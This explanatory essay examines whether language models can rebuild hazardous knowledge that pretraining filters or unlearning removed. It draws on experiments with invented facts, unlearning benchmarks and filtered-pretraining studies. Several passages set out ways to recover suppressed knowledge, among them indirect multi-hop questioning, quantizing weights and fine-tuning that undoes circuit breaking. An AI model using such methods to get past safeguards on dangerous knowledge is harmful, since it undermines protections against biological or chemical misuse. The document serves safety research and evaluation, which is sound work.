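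The ban did not last. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an encyclopedia entry on the case, describes how physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator and identified published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. After another letter about the bomb reached the press, the government gave up and an appeals court lifted the ban. *The Progressive* published the article in November 1979. The two sides never agreed on how much of Morland's account was already in print, so the case is weaker evidence than Swanson's work about what a reader can infer. But it does show that a synthesis is hard to withdraw when other people have access to the same sources.

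### Classifying a collection of unclassified facts

American classification rules still address this problem. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the usual standards for secrecy and that the individual items do not already reveal. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that, under an earlier order with the same rule, the US Navy told its classifiers to consider such compilations because it was storing and sending so much data.

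Specialists have disagreed about whether to classify collections of unclassified facts. Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge, argued in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991) that a mere collection of such facts should stay unclassified, because an adversary who can obtain the facts can also collect them. Quist relied on what officials called the keystone principle, which forbids dividing a secret into parts that are all unclassified. Under this principle, if the collected facts reveal a secret, at least one of them should have been classified.

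A dispute over US Army records shows the difficulty. A reporter requested readiness ratings for all 168 of the Army's major combat units. Under Army regulations, a single unit's rating was unclassified, but the Army refused to release the full set. A district court ordered the release, reasoning that different people could request the ratings one at a time. An appeals court reversed the decision and accepted that the collection was more sensitive than its parts. By then the Army had changed its regulations to classify the individual ratings as well, which is the remedy under Quist's principle.

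Quist also made an arithmetic argument that if releasing each item does zero damage, releasing all of them also does zero damage. This holds only if damage adds up item by item. In the family example, neither of the two harmless documents in corpus A revealed who Wyatt's mother was, but together they did. Quist would answer that one of them was never harmless, and that a classifier should have spotted this by assuming a highly qualified reader who knows all the related open material.

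That standard is much stricter than a document-level filter's, which judges each document separately. It is also easier for a government to apply than for a model developer. A government can withhold a readiness rating because it controls the records, but the information a developer needs to withhold may be in a chemistry textbook.

Quist treats a compilation differently when an expert has added to it, for example by selecting the reliable facts or commenting on them. In Quist's view, officials should then judge the expert's contribution as they would any other new information. A language model may supply that contribution itself.

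### Inference and aggregation in databases

Database designers faced a similar problem when they tried to give users access to some records but not others. In *NCSC Technical Report*, a review for the US National Computer Security Center, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues distinguish two forms of it. The inference problem is that users can deduce secret information from data they are allowed to see. The aggregation problem is that a collection of items can be more sensitive than any item in it. In both cases, information leaks without anyone breaking a security mechanism.

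Suppose a bakery keeps its five employees' salaries in a database. To protect individuals, the database answers only questions about the combined pay of at least four people. A user asks for the total pay of all five, which is $160,000, and then for the total without the manager, which is $112,000. Both questions comply with the rule, but the difference between the answers is the manager's salary, $48,000. *Secure Databases* (1979) defines this kind of failure as an overlap between the facts a user knows and the facts that user is not permitted to know. The known facts can include some that are not explicitly in the database.

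Some combinations are fairly easy to protect. A company may be happy to release a list of its staff and a list of its salaries as long as nobody can match them, and Ashby and colleagues say that designers can control this kind of association by labelling it as secret. They considered large collections of similar records an unsolved problem. For example, someone with a year of a bakery's flour delivery records could get a good idea of how much bread it makes, though they would learn little from a single delivery. *A systematic literature review of inference strategies* (Woodall and Brereton, 2010) found 127 ways around access rules in 63 sources.

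A database can record earlier queries and block the second salary query because of the first, but a document filter has no equivalent step.

Many researchers made the database inference problem manageable with a closed-world assumption, counting only inferences from some information in the database to other information in it. Ashby and colleagues object that a real adversary will also use specialist knowledge, common knowledge and common sense. A model trained on a filtered corpus has learned much of this from the documents the developer kept.

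## Laboratory experiments with planted and deleted facts

Nobody can list everything that Morland or the Livermore physicists had read, so it is hard to say how much they worked out for themselves. With language models, researchers can remove this doubt by inventing the facts. If they make up a man called Russ, his spouse and the town where the spouse was born, no web page will connect them. A model that names the town after training on documents that never directly link it to Russ has either inferred the answer or guessed it.

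Some teams plant clues to a fact in the training data and check whether the model infers the fact. Others delete a fact from a trained model and check whether it can still be deduced from the model's remaining knowledge.

### A city known only by its distances

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) starts from the worry that a model might infer a censored fact from the documents that remain. It studies a form of out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from facts seen in training that are not in the prompt. In this form, the model must combine many observations because no single one is enough to support the conclusion.

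In the best known of their five tasks, the team gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos labels such as "City 50337". Each of the 25,225 training examples, 5,045 per city, gave only the distance or compass direction between a labelled city and a known one. One example put City 50337 about 16,900 km from Sydney. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the labelled city, so the model could not just use a close neighbour's location as its answer. The team also added noise to the distances, in case the model had memorised the true figures.

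They then fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on these examples. The models predicted distances to faraway cities they had not trained on with an average error of 283 km, which shows only that they had learned the exercise. In the more revealing test, the team asked which city the label stood for, without giving distances in the prompt or letting the models write out their reasoning. The models named the right city 56 percent of the time. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked to pick the city's typical food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57 percent.

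A model could get some of these answers right by saying "Paris" whenever it saw any label. To rule this out, the team kept "Paris" as the target answer but asked about the other labels, and measured how often the model still gave it. A model that picked one of the five cities at random would score about 20 percent on this baseline. The trained models consistently did better than their baselines. Comparing them with the original GPT-3.5 would have been too easy a test, because models without this training often refuse to answer questions about a meaningless label.

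The other four tasks had less geography in them and gave more mixed results.

| Task | What each training example showed | What the model had to work out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but a consistent lean towards the right bias |
| Functions | One input and output of a named function | The formula | Good on simple formulas such as x + 14, weak on more complex ones |
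| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions were in use | Poor, though better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden zeros and ones is odd or even | Each hidden value | GPT-3.5 gave the right value a probability of 80 percent on average |

The coin task is informative because a model cannot solve it from a few lucky examples. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 percent confidence, a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from one that lands heads 80 percent of the time. The team used the probabilities each model gave to identify which coin it had trained on, and succeeded for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4.

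Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt, again without letting the model write out any reasoning. On every task, GPT-3.5 did worse this way than after fine-tuning. They concluded that the fine-tuned model had probably worked out the hidden value during training, rather than from recalled examples when asked.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the team tried with both models. On the city task, its distance error was about 180 km. On the other three, it was no better at the training exercise, so its advantage lay in what it inferred. OpenAI had not disclosed how the two models or their fine-tuning differed, so the team could not attribute the gain to model size.

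The results were unreliable even in these simple experiments, and Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to make the much harder inferences that would matter for safety. The set-up also helped the model, which saw thousands of clues in one format, all about a handful of hidden facts. In a filtered web corpus, the clues would come in many formats among billions of irrelevant sentences. The team notes that this could make inference harder, but that more varied data might also help.

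### Recognising a cause from its effects

A cook who tastes the honey cake and says "browned butter" is reasoning from an effect to its most likely cause. Philosophers call this abduction. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested it with three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. (The first two come from a 2023 experiment that introduced the idea of out-of-context reasoning. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), a model that had read that Pangolin speaks German replied in German when prompted as Pangolin.)

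The team fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot, with no sample conversations. They then showed each model a few exchanges in one chatbot's manner and asked the model to name the chatbot and describe its behaviour. GPT-4o recognised Pangolin. It mostly failed to recognise the other two, and it named Axolotl less often after seeing answers full of vowels than after seeing no examples. GPT-4o mini struggled with all three names. Both models described the behaviour more accurately than they named the chatbot, but that is weaker evidence because they could infer the behaviour from the examples.

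In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in stages on answers with more and more words beginning with vowels. A copy already trained on the description of Axolotl adopted this pattern more strongly than a copy without that earlier training. So training on a description can make a later skill easier to teach, even when the model cannot reliably state the connection between the two.

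### Joining two facts in one step

Compositional leakage often requires joining one fact to another, which is simpler than abduction. Researchers call each fact a hop. In the question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", the first hop leads from Russ to the spouse, called the bridge, and the second leads from the spouse to a city. Reasoning is latent if the model answers at once, without writing down the bridge.

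Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 such chains and fine-tuned four models on the separate facts, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 of the chains, they also included the combined question and its answer to teach the models how to join facts, and they tested the models on the other 243. The models could recall the individual facts, but when they answered the combined questions immediately, they did no better than chance. Results did not improve when the researchers made a model store the first fact in its earlier layers and the second in its later ones, or rewarded it for representing the spouse internally.

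Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, found a similar result with invented people and birth years. A model might learn that one person was born in 2000 and that another was born in the same year, then have to give the second person's birth year. There were 20 possible years, so a random guess would be right 5 percent of the time. Llama 2 13B scored 5 percent when the two facts came from separate training documents and 6 percent when they were next to each other. It scored 100 percent when the facts were in the prompt instead. On five similar tasks, it scored 85 to 100 percent with the facts in the prompt and roughly at chance when it had learned them in training.

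But Balesni and colleagues got latent reasoning to work under other conditions. Llama 3 8B beat chance when both invented facts were in the same training document. (Hu and colleagues found no such benefit, perhaps because their main tests did not also train the model on combined questions.) More importantly for filtering, Llama 3 8B also beat chance when one fact was invented and the other was real. For example, the team trained it on the fact that an invented woman's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The model recalled more than 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones, and answered about 20 percent of the combined questions correctly. If it had always combined the facts it recalled, it would have scored close to 65 percent, so it achieved a little under a third of that.

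Two later papers help explain why a real fact is easier to use. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small model from scratch on symbols that stood for people and relationships. The model learned every fact individually but was trained to combine only some of them. It could then combine two facts in a new pair if the second had been the second step of a combination in training, even if the first had never been part of one. If the second fact had only appeared by itself, the model failed however long it was trained.

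Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to the order of the model's layers. The lower layers worked out the bridge, and the upper layers then had to look up a fact about it. But when the model learned single facts, the upper layers had only needed to pass on answers that the lower layers had already found. When the team redesigned the model to pass its output through the same layers a second time, the model succeeded on every type of combination.

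Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, repeated the exercise in English with 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The pretraining text for one group included statements that joined facts, such as the date of birth of a person's friend, while the text for the other group contained only plain biographies. In the best case, a GPT-2 model correctly answered 76 percent of two-hop questions about people in the first group, none of which it had practised in fine-tuning. No version scored above 2 percent for the second group, although some recalled 97 percent of the single facts. Accuracy on three-hop questions was only 1 or 2 percent for both groups. The largest of these models had 774 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

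These findings suggest that experiments with invented facts may underestimate compositional leakage. An invented birthplace appears in a few plain sentences, whereas the fact that browned butter tastes nutty appears in recipes, reviews and cookery lessons that use it alongside other facts. Zhang and colleagues' evidence suggests that a model can connect this second kind of fact to something new. Most of the general science that a filter leaves behind is also of this kind. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether a model would learn to combine related facts from long documents in which they naturally appear together.

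### Real facts and larger models

Researchers can test the largest models on real facts, but they can't be as sure as with invented facts that a model reached its answer by combining separate facts. Asked which country hosted the Olympics in the year an actress was born, a model may answer "United States" because that is so often the answer. Her name and the country may also have appeared in the same training document. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore drop every question whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

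Newer models do much better on such questions. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests models on questions that combine unrelated real facts. One asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Answering immediately, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of the two-hop questions and 34 percent of the three-hop questions right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31 and 7 percent. Few web pages can have linked Tesla's age to radon, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the correct answers.

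Size alone does not guarantee that a model can combine facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test of models with eight billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, named someone else born in the same year as each, and asked for the birth year of one of those others. No model reliably beat the one-in-three chance of guessing right. According to the paper, latent two-hop reasoning emerges late. A developer who tests a small model, or tests partway through training, could therefore easily miss an ability that the finished model will have.

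### When the model may write its reasoning down

Almost all of these failures disappear when the model can write out its steps. In experiments by Balesni and colleagues, the same models that scored at chance could answer most of the combined questions if they first wrote down who Russ's spouse was. The researchers suggest that the written name becomes new input, so the model can start the second lookup from the beginning, as it would for a simple question about that person. This explanation fits what Zhang and colleagues saw inside their model.

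Latent reasoning still matters when a model can write out its reasoning steps. *Physics of Language Models* notes that a model that can silently join two facts at each written step could, in principle, follow a chain twice as long with the same amount of writing.

Writing out facts before answering does not help if the model cannot find the right fact. Hu and colleagues trained their models to do this, and it improved comparisons of two people's birth years, where the question names both people. It did not help when the model first had to recall another person, not named in the question, who shared somebody's birth year.

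This difference matters for hazardous knowledge. A two-hop question specifies the chain to follow, since "Russ's spouse" shows which fact to look up next. Somebody who wants the honey cake recipe can ask only how to make the cake, so the model has to work out on its own that butter and resting time matter. Swanson's software had the same limitation, and a human expert had to choose among the links it listed.

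Even so, the chance-level scores come from tests that kept models from writing out their reasoning. Current models write long chains of reasoning by default, and real users would not stop them.

### Deleting a fact along with whatever implies it

Deletion experiments start from the opposite end. The researchers know that the model has learned a fact, try to remove it, and look for ways in which it survives. Wu and colleagues' deep unlearning, which requires that the remaining facts no longer imply the deleted one, can be worked through by hand for a small family. Suppose a model knows six facts about the family used earlier to compare two corpora:

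1. Camila's child is Wyatt.
2. Wyatt's mother is Camila.
3. Camila's husband is Xavier.
4. Xavier's wife is Camila.
5. Wyatt's father is Xavier.
6. Xavier's child is Wyatt.

Suppose also that anyone can read a relationship in both directions, and that a husband's child is also his wife's. To remove fact 1, the developer must also remove fact 2, which is the same relationship in reverse. The remaining four facts still imply fact 1, because Camila is married to Xavier and Xavier is Wyatt's father. The developer must therefore also delete either both facts about the marriage (3 and 4) or both facts about Xavier's fatherhood (5 and 6). Deleting only facts 3 and 5 would fail, because facts 4 and 6 imply them. Removing one fact therefore means removing four of the six. If Wyatt had a sister whose mother was known to be Camila, the developer would have to delete facts to block that inference as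 well.

Wu and colleagues compare a method's deletions with each smallest sufficient set of deletions, and the score is the largest fraction of any one set that the method completed. They call this score recall, but it is unrelated to the recall of a document filter. A method that deleted facts 1, 2 and 5 would score 0.75, because it would have completed three quarters of one set and half of the other. It would also have left untouched facts 3 and 4, the only ones it was allowed to keep. The method would do well by this measure, yet fact 6 would restore fact 5 and therefore the fact the method was supposed to remove.

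In Wu and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, could remove a target fact alone with little other damage. Removing the supporting facts as well was much harder. Three of the four unlearning methods worked better on models with seven or eight billion parameters than on models with about 1.5 billion. Wu and colleagues suspect that larger models better capture how facts are connected, which would help an unlearning method remove neighbouring facts too. This might also help a model rebuild a deleted fact, though they did not test it.

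The deep unlearning experiments tested whether the surviving facts imply the target by applying the rules to them outside the model. They did not test whether the model itself could draw the conclusion. Deep unlearning therefore measures what an attacker could deduce by hand after extracting the remaining facts. The two-hop experiments suggest that a model answering immediately might deduce much less. A model reasoning in writing might deduce nearly as much.

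*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) comes closer to a real attack by using a capable language model as the adversary, because an adversary can use indirect questions to reconstruct a deleted fact from related ones. According to the paper, models also never knew some facts well, particularly facts about obscure people. Evaluators who count these as successful deletions will overestimate how well the method works. Tests of a filter can likewise overstate its effect when they use questions that even the unfiltered model could barely answer.

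### Asking for a deleted fact indirectly

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, a benchmark from August 2026, tests whether a model can still use a deleted fact when nobody asks for it directly. It covers six forms of reasoning: following a chain of facts, applying a general rule to a case, recognising a thing under another name, combining two conditions, eliminating alternatives, and reasoning backwards from a false consequence.

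To build a chain question, the team joined a fact to be deleted, such as that a man named Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, to a second fact, such as that France is in Europe. A language model then wrote a question about which continent he held citizenship in, without mentioning France. A second model broke each question into its parts to check that answering it required both facts. The questions came from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books.

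The team applied six unlearning methods to three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and measured the fall in accuracy:

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before)

A score of 100 percent means the model gets everything wrong, and a negative score means it answers better than before. The figures below are percentages for Llama 3.1 8B. The task vector method takes the weight change that extra training on the unwanted text would produce and subtracts it from the model's weights. Attention shifting weakens the model's response to key words in that text.

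| Method | Direct question | Chain | Elimination | Backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | 71.0 | −43.9 |

No single form of question exposed the most information in every case. Chain questions exposed more than direct questions in ten of the 18 combinations of model and method, and less in the other eight. But most methods had some form of question that exposed far more than direct questions, so a developer who tested only one form could be badly misled.

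The benchmark is a weaker test of compositional leakage than its multi-hop questions suggest. The model needs the deleted fact to reach the answer "Europe", so a correct answer usually means that the fact is still in the model and the method only blocked direct access to it. The model might also have guessed "Europe" from the name, and a question that works by elimination can give away part of the answer.

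The benchmark's recovery attacks support the first explanation. One of them, quantization, stores the model's weights with less precision. On Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered 86 percent of the answers that gradient ascent had suppressed for direct questions, and 89 percent for multi-hop questions. Rounding the weights adds no knowledge, so the answers must still have been in the model. Stronger unlearning methods did more damage to the model. The method with the highest forget quality on the Wikidata questions, 93 percent, also resisted recovery well, but it halved Llama's score on a general reasoning test.

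A filtered model should not have this weakness, because it never stored the deleted documents. Failures of unlearning are therefore a poor guide to how much of the removed knowledge a filtered model could recover. To measure that, researchers need a model that was never trained on the facts.

### Correct answers about authors the model never met

TOFU, a common unlearning benchmark, consists of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget some of them. They fine-tune another copy, the retain model, only on the authors that the first copy is meant to keep, and use it as the standard of perfect forgetting. Wang and colleagues point out, though, that TOFU does not check whether a model could reconstruct the deleted facts from related knowledge.

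*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested both copies on 400 questions about 20 authors who were absent from the retain model's training data. GPT-4o judged whether each answer revealed the deleted information. The copy trained on everything revealed it for 98.25 percent of the questions, and the retain model for 23.75 percent. On indirect questions that left out the author's name, the figures were 15.6 and 3.6 percent. On both types of question, the retain model's rate was a little under a quarter of the other copy's.

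The retain model had stored nothing from the deleted text, but a developer who saw these figures without knowing how the model was made might conclude that a quarter of the knowledge had survived. The example that Kim and colleagues print shows how the model may have produced similar answers without that text. The model was asked what inspiration an author called Elvin Mammadov drew from his home city, Baku. The deleted answer mentions the city's rich culture, history and bustling life. The retain model, which had seen no text about Mammadov in training, cited Baku's "rich history, diverse culture, and lively atmosphere".

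The model can produce that answer without piecing together clues. The city is in the question, the model knows a little about Baku, and it learned from the data on the other 180 authors how answers in this dataset tend to sound. Kim and colleagues attribute such matches to common biases in the data. The judge may also have been lenient, because they define leakage as specific information that nobody could infer from the question alone, and the Baku answer hardly qualifies.

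This explanation is less plausible for other questions. For example, one deleted fact is that the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author, is a civil engineer. The other invented authors' profiles don't establish his occupation, so the retain model could not have deduced it. It could still have answered correctly by luck if engineers were common among the other fathers.

Kim and colleagues do not say how many of the 95 answers were guesses of each kind, but strict deduction probably explains very few of them, since TOFU's fictional authors have no family ties or shared history to reason from. Two further tests would help separate the rest. Asking the original model the same questions, before it had read the TOFU profiles, would show how much came from general knowledge. Comparing each answer with the deleted answers for other fictional authors, much as Treutlein and colleagues shuffled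 their prompts, would show how much came from the style the profiles share.

Test questions with ordinary answers will overstate leakage, because a filtered model can answer them correctly without rebuilding what was deleted. If it says that the honey cake bakes at 180°C, it may be right only because many cakes bake at about that temperature. Browning the butter is unusual in a cake recipe, so a model that suggested it would be much stronger evidence of reconstruction. The error will be largest where the hazardous procedure resembles harmless ones.

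A model can also score below the retain model without knowing less. The method that Kim and colleagues propose leaks on only 2.25 percent of direct questions because it compares each draft answer with a list of forbidden facts and rewrites any that match. This suppresses lucky guesses along with real knowledge. Filtering the training data does not check the model's answers, so the lowest leak rate it can reach is the rate at which a well-read model that never learned the facts would guess them correctly.

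### From invented facts to practical skills

These experiments could understate or overstate the leakage that worries developers. They could understate it because the test conditions were often harder for the models than real use. Many of the models were small or are now old, they usually had to answer without writing out their reasoning first, and the planted facts appeared in too few settings for the models to learn to use them. Real scientific facts, larger models and written reasoning each raised the success rate, so chance-level scores on two-hop questions about people like Russ should not reassure developers.

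In other respects the experiments were easier than the real task. The question usually named the chain to follow, every needed fact was in the training data, and the answer was a single word that was either right or wrong. Rebuilding a hazardous procedure from harmless documents would also require deciding which facts matter, filling gaps that no document covers and noticing when a step has gone wrong.

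Longer tasks are harder to complete even when the individual steps are no harder. If a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, and one error ruins the result, it will complete a two-step task 81 percent of the time but a twenty-step task only 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it would complete the twenty-step task 82 percent of the time. A modest gain in reliability per step can therefore make a model that rarely completes long tasks succeed at most of them, while a test of two-step questions would show a much smaller rise, from 81 to 98 percent. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the model never catches them. A model that checks its work, or a user who can see that a step has failed and try again, would do better.

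A practical task can also have many solutions, whereas a deleted fact, such as where Russ's spouse was born, has only one correct answer. A model that cannot recover the bakery's method for making honey cake might find a different one that works as well, and none of these experiments would count that as a success.

These experiments show that models can infer facts that no training document states, and that their ability to do so depends heavily on how they encountered the clues and whether they can reason in writing. The results cannot be used to estimate the rate of leakage for biology or chemistry. Most of the teams also added their facts to a model that had already finished pretraining, whereas a filter changes what the model learns from the start.

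## Language models trained from scratch on filtered text

Researchers can measure a filter's effect by training two models from scratch, one on the full corpus and one on the filtered corpus, and giving both the same tests. The second model is never trained on the deleted documents, so any knowledge it has of the hazardous subject comes from text that the filter kept. The method is expensive. O'Brien and colleagues did their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000, and their models still lagged behind others of the same size.

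### A biology filter at 6.9 billion parameters

The team trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion were half web pages and half more specialised text, mainly scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of following instructions. The team added extra science to this mixture so that the unfiltered model would score high enough on WMDP's biology questions for a drop to be detectable.

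Both main filters started from the list of 6,178 technical terms. The keyword filter deleted every document with at least two of them, which removed 8.4 percent (about 35 million) of the documents in the first stage and 9.4 percent of those in the final mixture. The mixed filter worked the same way in the first stage but used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the final mixture, so it removed 5 percent there.

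The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with chance at 25 percent. The last column gives the surviving share for the keyword filter, then for the mixed filter.

| Test | No filter | Keyword filter | Mixed filter | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 biology questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 | 54% and 58% |
| 405 questions that other models could guess from the options | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 | 50% and 66% |
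| The other 868 questions | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 | 53% and 49% |
| 1,076 fill-in questions | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 | none and 16% |

In the fill-in version, the researchers calculate the probability the model gives each of the four options as a continuation of the question, without showing it the options together. They adjust for length and count the most probable option as the model's answer. The keyword-filtered model scored at chance on this test, but on multiple choice it kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. A developer could therefore report that the filter removed all of the knowledge or only half of it, depending on the test format.

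Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests does not explain the filtered models' lower scores. The team gave an unfiltered and a filtered model extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice practice documents, and both gained about two points.

Guessing explains more. When three larger models saw only the answer options, without the questions, they still got 50 to 55 percent right. The 405 questions in the second row are those that all three guessed correctly. Removing them helps, but it leaves in every question that only one or two of the models guessed. The published percentages imply that the three models would get between 27 and 34 percent of the other 868 questions right without reading them. The filtered models scored 34 and 35 percent on those questions after reading them, so very little of their margin over chance has to be knowledge of biology. (The guessing models were much larger,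 and may have been better at guessing.)

The fill-in test, by contrast, leaves little room to see a difference, because even the unfiltered model beat chance by only 11 points. With 1,076 questions, chance variation can move a score by about 2.6 points in either direction, so the filtered model could score at chance even if nearly a fifth of the knowledge had survived. The fill-in score is probably the better measure of how many facts the model could recall, but it is not precise enough to show that the model could recall none.

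One failed experiment shows that these scores track knowledge only loosely. The team had a language model rewrite biology papers so that the facts in them were wrong, then trained filtered models on the results, hoping to make the missing knowledge even harder to recover. On most tests, the scores were more likely to rise than fall. The false statements cannot have taught the models correct answers, and the researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language and so better at guessing. This matters when testing for compositional leakage, because training on more harmless biology can raise a model's score on hazardous questions even if the model has inferred nothing.

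### How much harmless biology the filter took with it

The team did not measure the filter's recall on the training corpus itself, because labelling enough documents would have been too much work. They reasoned that recall must have been high enough because the models scored close to chance. The inference in the Oxford press release runs the other way, from the removal of the documents to the absence of the capability.

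It is also unclear which deletions produced the result. In a sample of the removed documents, the researchers found many ordinary biomedical papers, as well as a report on oil prices and an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament that both mentioned Covid. A filter this broad removes hazardous documents along with much of the related science from which a model might have worked out their contents.

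O'Brien and colleagues expect better engineering to produce more precise filters, which would delete less of the harmless text. That would help the model's general knowledge of biology, but it might also increase compositional leakage, because the filter would keep supporting material that the cruder one removed. Their results are good evidence about filters that remove a wide range of biology text, and weaker evidence about the narrower filters that a commercial developer would prefer.

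### Fine-tuning and the open-book test

Fine-tuning is another way to check what a model has stored. If a filtered model had already pieced together most of the missing knowledge, a little training on related text should bring it out. The team trained its models on 24,453 papers close to the filtered subject, going through them twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining.

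A second attack trained the models further on encyclopedia text unrelated to the subject. It soon undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text, but it did not change the filtered models' scores. Further training on any topic often restores knowledge that a defence has only hidden, so the unchanged scores suggest that the filtered models had little such knowledge.

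The open-book test measured how well these models could use the knowledge when they were given it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote a question from each of 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. It was told to write questions that experts could answer from memory and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model then took the test without the abstracts (closed-book) and with them (open-book). The filtered models did well on the open-book version.

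So the filter had removed facts but left the model able to read and use them when they were supplied. This does not demonstrate compositional leakage, because each abstract contained the answer and the model did not have to work it out from several harmless documents. The researchers also point out that a search tool supplying such passages would add limited danger, since a person with the same tool could read the passages without the model. This is less reassuring if the model can combine several passages that the person would not have known to look for.

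### Anthropic's filter, and the two thirds that survived

Filtering left much more of the score intact in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, which gives the surviving share of about two thirds mentioned earlier. Each accuracy figure has a margin of 0.4 points, so the share could be as low as 59 percent or as high as 75 percent if both were wrong by the full margin in opposite directions.

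This was partly the researchers' choice, because the classifier gave every document a score and they could delete more by lowering the threshold. They picked a threshold at which no score on their tests of harmless ability fell significantly. Deleting more would mainly have reduced the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

The classifier probably also missed hazardous documents. The team had no labelled examples, so it had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write hazardous ones by answering WMDP questions and harmless ones by answering ordinary science exam questions. The classifier's F1 score of 0.94 measures how well it separated these artificial answers, and web pages may look quite different. The team also tried adding its more compute-intensive classifier, which had the higher F1 score, as a second step after this one. The model trained on the output of this two-step filter did slightly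 better on the hazardous questions than a model trained with no filter. The researchers suggest that the artificial documents may have been a poor match for real ones.

They also read samples of the documents their classifier had flagged and agreed that these were hazardous. This checked the classifier's precision, but checking its recall would have required reading samples of the documents the filter kept.

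The test itself may account for another part of the remainder. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions, far above either of these models, so even a weak tendency to favour longer answers could add a few points over chance. WMDP also deliberately tests science closely related to the hazard. If a model still has all its chemistry and biology knowledge, its training textbooks will have included the answers to some questions, and it may be able to infer others.

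A single pair of scores isn't enough to determine how much each of these causes contributed to the remaining 5.8 points. Compositional leakage could account for most of them or none. Giving the filtered model the answer options without the questions would at least have shown how much came from guessing.

### Medical sentences in documents about something else

Rathi and Radford provide better evidence about one cause, fragment leakage. They tried to remove medicine from an educational web corpus while keeping biology, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to compare two filters. The document filter deleted whole documents, while the token filter replaced only the medical tokens with placeholders.

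They measured the effect as a compute slowdown. First they trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted how well each predicted medical text against the computation used to train it. Then they used the plot to find how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as poorly as a filtered model did. The slowdown is the filtered model's training computation divided by that amount. For the largest model, it was about 30 with the document filter and more than 7,000 with the token filter.

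These numbers are closer than they look, because even a slight improvement in a model's predictions takes a lot of computation. For the same reason, a 7,000-fold slowdown does not mean that the model knows 7,000 times less. If every tenfold increase in computation lowered the loss by 10 percent, a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 17 percent higher than the unfiltered model's, and a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 50 percent higher. These percentages are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

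The gap is still large, and medical fragments are the natural explanation. One of the texts that Rathi and Radford print, about hydroponic farming, mentions foodborne illness in a single sentence. Such sentences add up over an entire corpus, as the stray French quotations did for GPT-2.

The document classifier had an F1 score of 0.94 at sorting documents, and the token classifier had an F1 score of 0.89 at sorting tokens. A developer choosing by these scores would have picked the document classifier, which was the worse filter. Its score does not account for medical sentences in documents that it correctly classified as non-medical.

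Rathi and Radford acknowledge that comparing the filters by loss favours their token filter, which never trains the model to predict medical words. The two filters differed less on multiple-choice medical exams. Both brought the model close to chance on two large exams, although the token-filtered model did worse on one of these and on a third set of questions. The difference was clear again when the models wrote free answers to common health questions. A judge model scored the token-filtered model's answers at least ten times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model's, while the document filter had a milder effect.

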